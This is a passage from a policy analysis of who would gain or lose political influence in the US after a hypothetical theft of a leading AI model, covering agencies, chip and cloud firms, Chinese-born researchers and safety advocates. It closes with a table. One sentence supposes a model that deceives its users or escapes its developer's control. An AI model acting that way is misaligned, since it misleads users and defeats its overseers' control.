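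Investors didn't treat the order as lasting harm to Anthropic. Five months later the company raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). But the controls had been brief and nobody had stolen anything, so this is weak evidence of how investors would react if a Chinese company were selling access to a stolen copy of its model.

Competitors could also take advantage of a scandal. Amazon invests in Anthropic, sells it computing power and builds its own models, and in June it raised concerns about Anthropic's safety with Bessent. Even if the concern was sincere, the episode shows that a well-connected company can influence what the government does to another.

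*What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, in Out of Control, a newsletter opposed to licensing AI models, suggested that the order might even have helped Anthropic by setting a precedent for blocking dangerous models. Anthropic wanted governments to have that power. The suggestion seems exaggerated, because Anthropic had asked for a power defined by Congress but received a letter from Lutnick instead. But the newsletter is right that a company can lose sales and still move policy in the direction it prefers.

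### Small and open developers

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that controls based on computing power favor the owners of large data centers. The mirage is the belief that a model's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into it. Governments like to measure computing power because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can observe a user's intentions. But Ukraine's military runs models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models on modest chips, so a dangerous system can fall far below any computing limit.

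In Gupta and Reddie's account, the choice of measure also shifts power. Once the rules depend on large computing facilities, officials need the owners' cooperation to learn what happens inside them, so the owners can influence which risks the government studies and what oversight seems practical. Large firms can afford reports, evaluator visits and secure buildings, but small laboratories and public-interest researchers often can't. Gupta and Reddie add that Washington never clearly defined the harm it wanted to prevent, which made it easier for the administration to treat the sale of H200 chips to China as a business question.

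The argument is plausible, but Gupta and Reddie don't measure what compliance costs. Thresholds can also protect small developers. California reserves its heaviest duties for companies above a revenue limit, so the company most at risk is one just above that limit, which has the same duties as OpenAI but a fraction of its income. Training cost is also a more sensible measure for theft than for weapons, since it roughly indicates what a thief saves by stealing the model.

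If Congress decided that a Chinese copy of a model was a national disaster, members might ask why an American developer should be free to publish the weights of a similar one. Before any theft, though, the administration was encouraging such releases. In August, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said he wanted the whole planet to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The same day, the White House told developers that its voluntary testing program would not cover open-weight models. A theft could lead Washington to subsidize open models somewhat below the frontier while discouraging the release of the most capable ones.

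### Chips, clouds and guards

Chip makers that sell abroad would almost certainly lose influence, because a stolen model is far more useful to a thief with plenty of chips. Nvidia's position in late 2026 shows how quickly a spying story can weaken a lobby. The president could limit this loss of influence if he wanted chip sales to China to continue, and strong US demand would keep Nvidia rich.

Cloud companies have better prospects. They own guarded buildings and already host government data, so they could offer AI developers a safer place for their weights. Oracle, which runs a large cloud business, gained a stake in TikTok's American venture. But cloud companies may lose some foreign business because of the November rule on remote access to chips. A theft from a rented data center would also put them in the same position as the robbed developer.

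Security contractors would gain work vetting staff, monitoring networks and guarding buildings. They also have allies in government. In November Trump nominated the security chief of Palantir, a data company with large defense contracts, to lead the cybersecurity agency CISA. But contractors can also give hackers a way in. The hackers who took the government's personnel files in 2015 had used a login stolen from a company that did background checks.

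### Foreign-born researchers

Researchers born in China would probably lose the most. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that in 2022 about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than the share who had earned them in the United States. New limits on foreign staff could cut these researchers off from the best models, and those who were already US citizens could still face suspicion.

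The clearest precedent is the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. According to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*, the department charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of Chinese origin, often for not disclosing ties to China rather than for spying. Several prosecutions failed, including the case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT. The department ended the program in February 2022. A day later, Thorp (2022) wrote in *The China Initiative must end* that the program had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China early.

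Shortly before the program ended, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. Their paper, *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), reported that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 percent said they would avoid applying for more. Participation was voluntary, so the most worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, and many people who think about leaving never go.

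*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examined an investigation by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) into researchers' foreign ties. After the investigation, scientists who had worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences, and their work had less impact. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study said the investigations had harmed their research, and two had lost NIH funding for several years. The agency's director later acknowledged that some researchers felt it had unfairly targeted people of Chinese descent, according to *Pandora's Box*.

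AI companies rarely depend on federal grants, so their staff might feel less of this pressure. The companies also have the means to resist it, whereas university scientists had nobody that powerful to argue for them. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the June order soon after it was issued.

Suspicion is sometimes justified, as Linwei Ding's conviction shows. But checks on everyone who can copy sensitive files would be more likely to catch a thief like him than checks based on ancestry, which helped nobody in the Wen Ho Lee case. At the June hearing of the House's China committee, John Yang of the civic group Asian Americans Advancing Justice asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer," according to Magnier. Other witnesses and lawmakers agreed that broad measures against students and researchers of Chinese descent would weaken American security.

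### The choice facing safety advocates

After a theft, security officials might impose some of the binding rules that safety advocates want and Congress has not passed, but in a form that outsiders could not check. Advocates would have to decide whether such rules were worth supporting.

The best recent argument for safety advocates to ally with security hawks comes from cryptography. VandeHei reports that at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. Many safety advocates want companies to pause dangerous research, and the fear of theft helped produce such a request. The same reasoning could extend to training stronger models,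 because a company that can't keep its models from Chinese spies would be building them for China as well.

The example is limited because it is unclear whether every company paused, and because the research threatened secrets that the NSA itself must protect. The agency might care less about a model that deceives its users or escapes its developer's control. A theft would also hurt advocates of a general slowdown, since opponents would say that China now had the same model and would not wait. Trump was already calling such advocates doomers when American companies were thought to be comfortably ahead.

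Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) warn in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race lowers safety standards. They start from nuclear engineering, where experts test a design against a level of risk that society has accepted. Chauncey Starr, a former Manhattan Project engineer, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people. He thought that in a democracy experts should measure a risk, while the public and its representatives decide how much of it to accept.

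AI has no agreed limit on acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and some safety organizations have filled the gap themselves, citing a race with China and speculative dangers of extinction to justify rapid military use. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism." Engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" remain in use, but the tests no longer compare a system with an accepted limit. The two argue that this also harms national security, because adversaries can exploit unreliable AI in weapons and infrastructure.

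They are too quick to group safety organizations with companies that want faster military adoption, since many of those organizations want the opposite. They also say nobody had set a threshold for AI, which makes it hard to show that one fell. But their question about who decides applies directly to the NSA's classified test, because an agency chooses the threshold, the public can't see it, and a developer can't contest the result.

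The disagreement is over whether security officials would protect people from a model's owner as well as from a thief. They sometimes do, as when the June order led Anthropic to improve Fable's safeguards. But without published results, advocates would have to trust the government's claims about that protection. Advocates would have the most bargaining power before Congress voted on a security bill, when its sponsors still needed support and might accept independent audits in return.

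### Bias, labor and privacy groups

Groups that work on bias would probably get less attention, because a theft has little to do with discrimination. Their influence was already shrinking, as Britain's renamed institute and the lawsuit against Colorado's law show. Fear about jobs is more likely to keep its influence, since it moved candidates of both parties in the midterms and a theft would not make it go away. Unions might also recruit AI employees who objected to surveillance and vetting.

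Privacy groups could win a narrow measure, like the limit on data brokers that Congress passed alongside the TikTok law, but they would also have to fight new monitoring of employees and perhaps of ordinary users. Trump has said that Clayton's task force will consult consumer, public interest and religious groups, but Fortune and Carter list none among its members.

The directions below are judgments about the first year or two after a publicized theft.

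| Actor | Likely direction | Strength of evidence | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Gain | Fairly strong | Congress blames its chip sales or moves licensing elsewhere |
| NSA | Gain | Fairly strong | Investigators find that it missed clear warnings |
| Pentagon | Small gain | Weak | Congress refuses new money |
| CAISI | Keeps testing, loses its public role | Moderate | Congress orders it to publish |
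| Congressional committees | Quick gain | Strong | Officials keep the facts secret |
| State legislatures | Little change at first | Moderate | Congress overrides their laws |
| Courts | Little change | Weak | A large developer sues and does not settle |
| Robbed company | Loss, perhaps temporary | Moderate | It shows that it had taken good care |
| Other leading AI companies | Gain | Moderate | Investigators find the same weaknesses there |
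| Smaller developers | Loss | Weak | Congress exempts them or pays their costs |
| Open-weight developers | Uncertain | Weak | Depends on whether Washington fears or funds their best models |
| Chip makers selling abroad | Loss | Strong | The president protects a trade deal with China |
| Cloud companies | Gain at home | Moderate | The thief got in through a rented data center |
| Security contractors | Gain | Weak | The thief got in through a contractor |
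| Researchers born in China | Loss | Strong for universities, weaker for companies | Vetting depends on access, not origin |
| Safety groups | More rules, less public scrutiny | Mixed | Independent audits become part of the security law |
| Bias, labor and privacy groups | Loss for bias groups, mixed for the others | Weak | Someone uses the stolen model against ordinary people |
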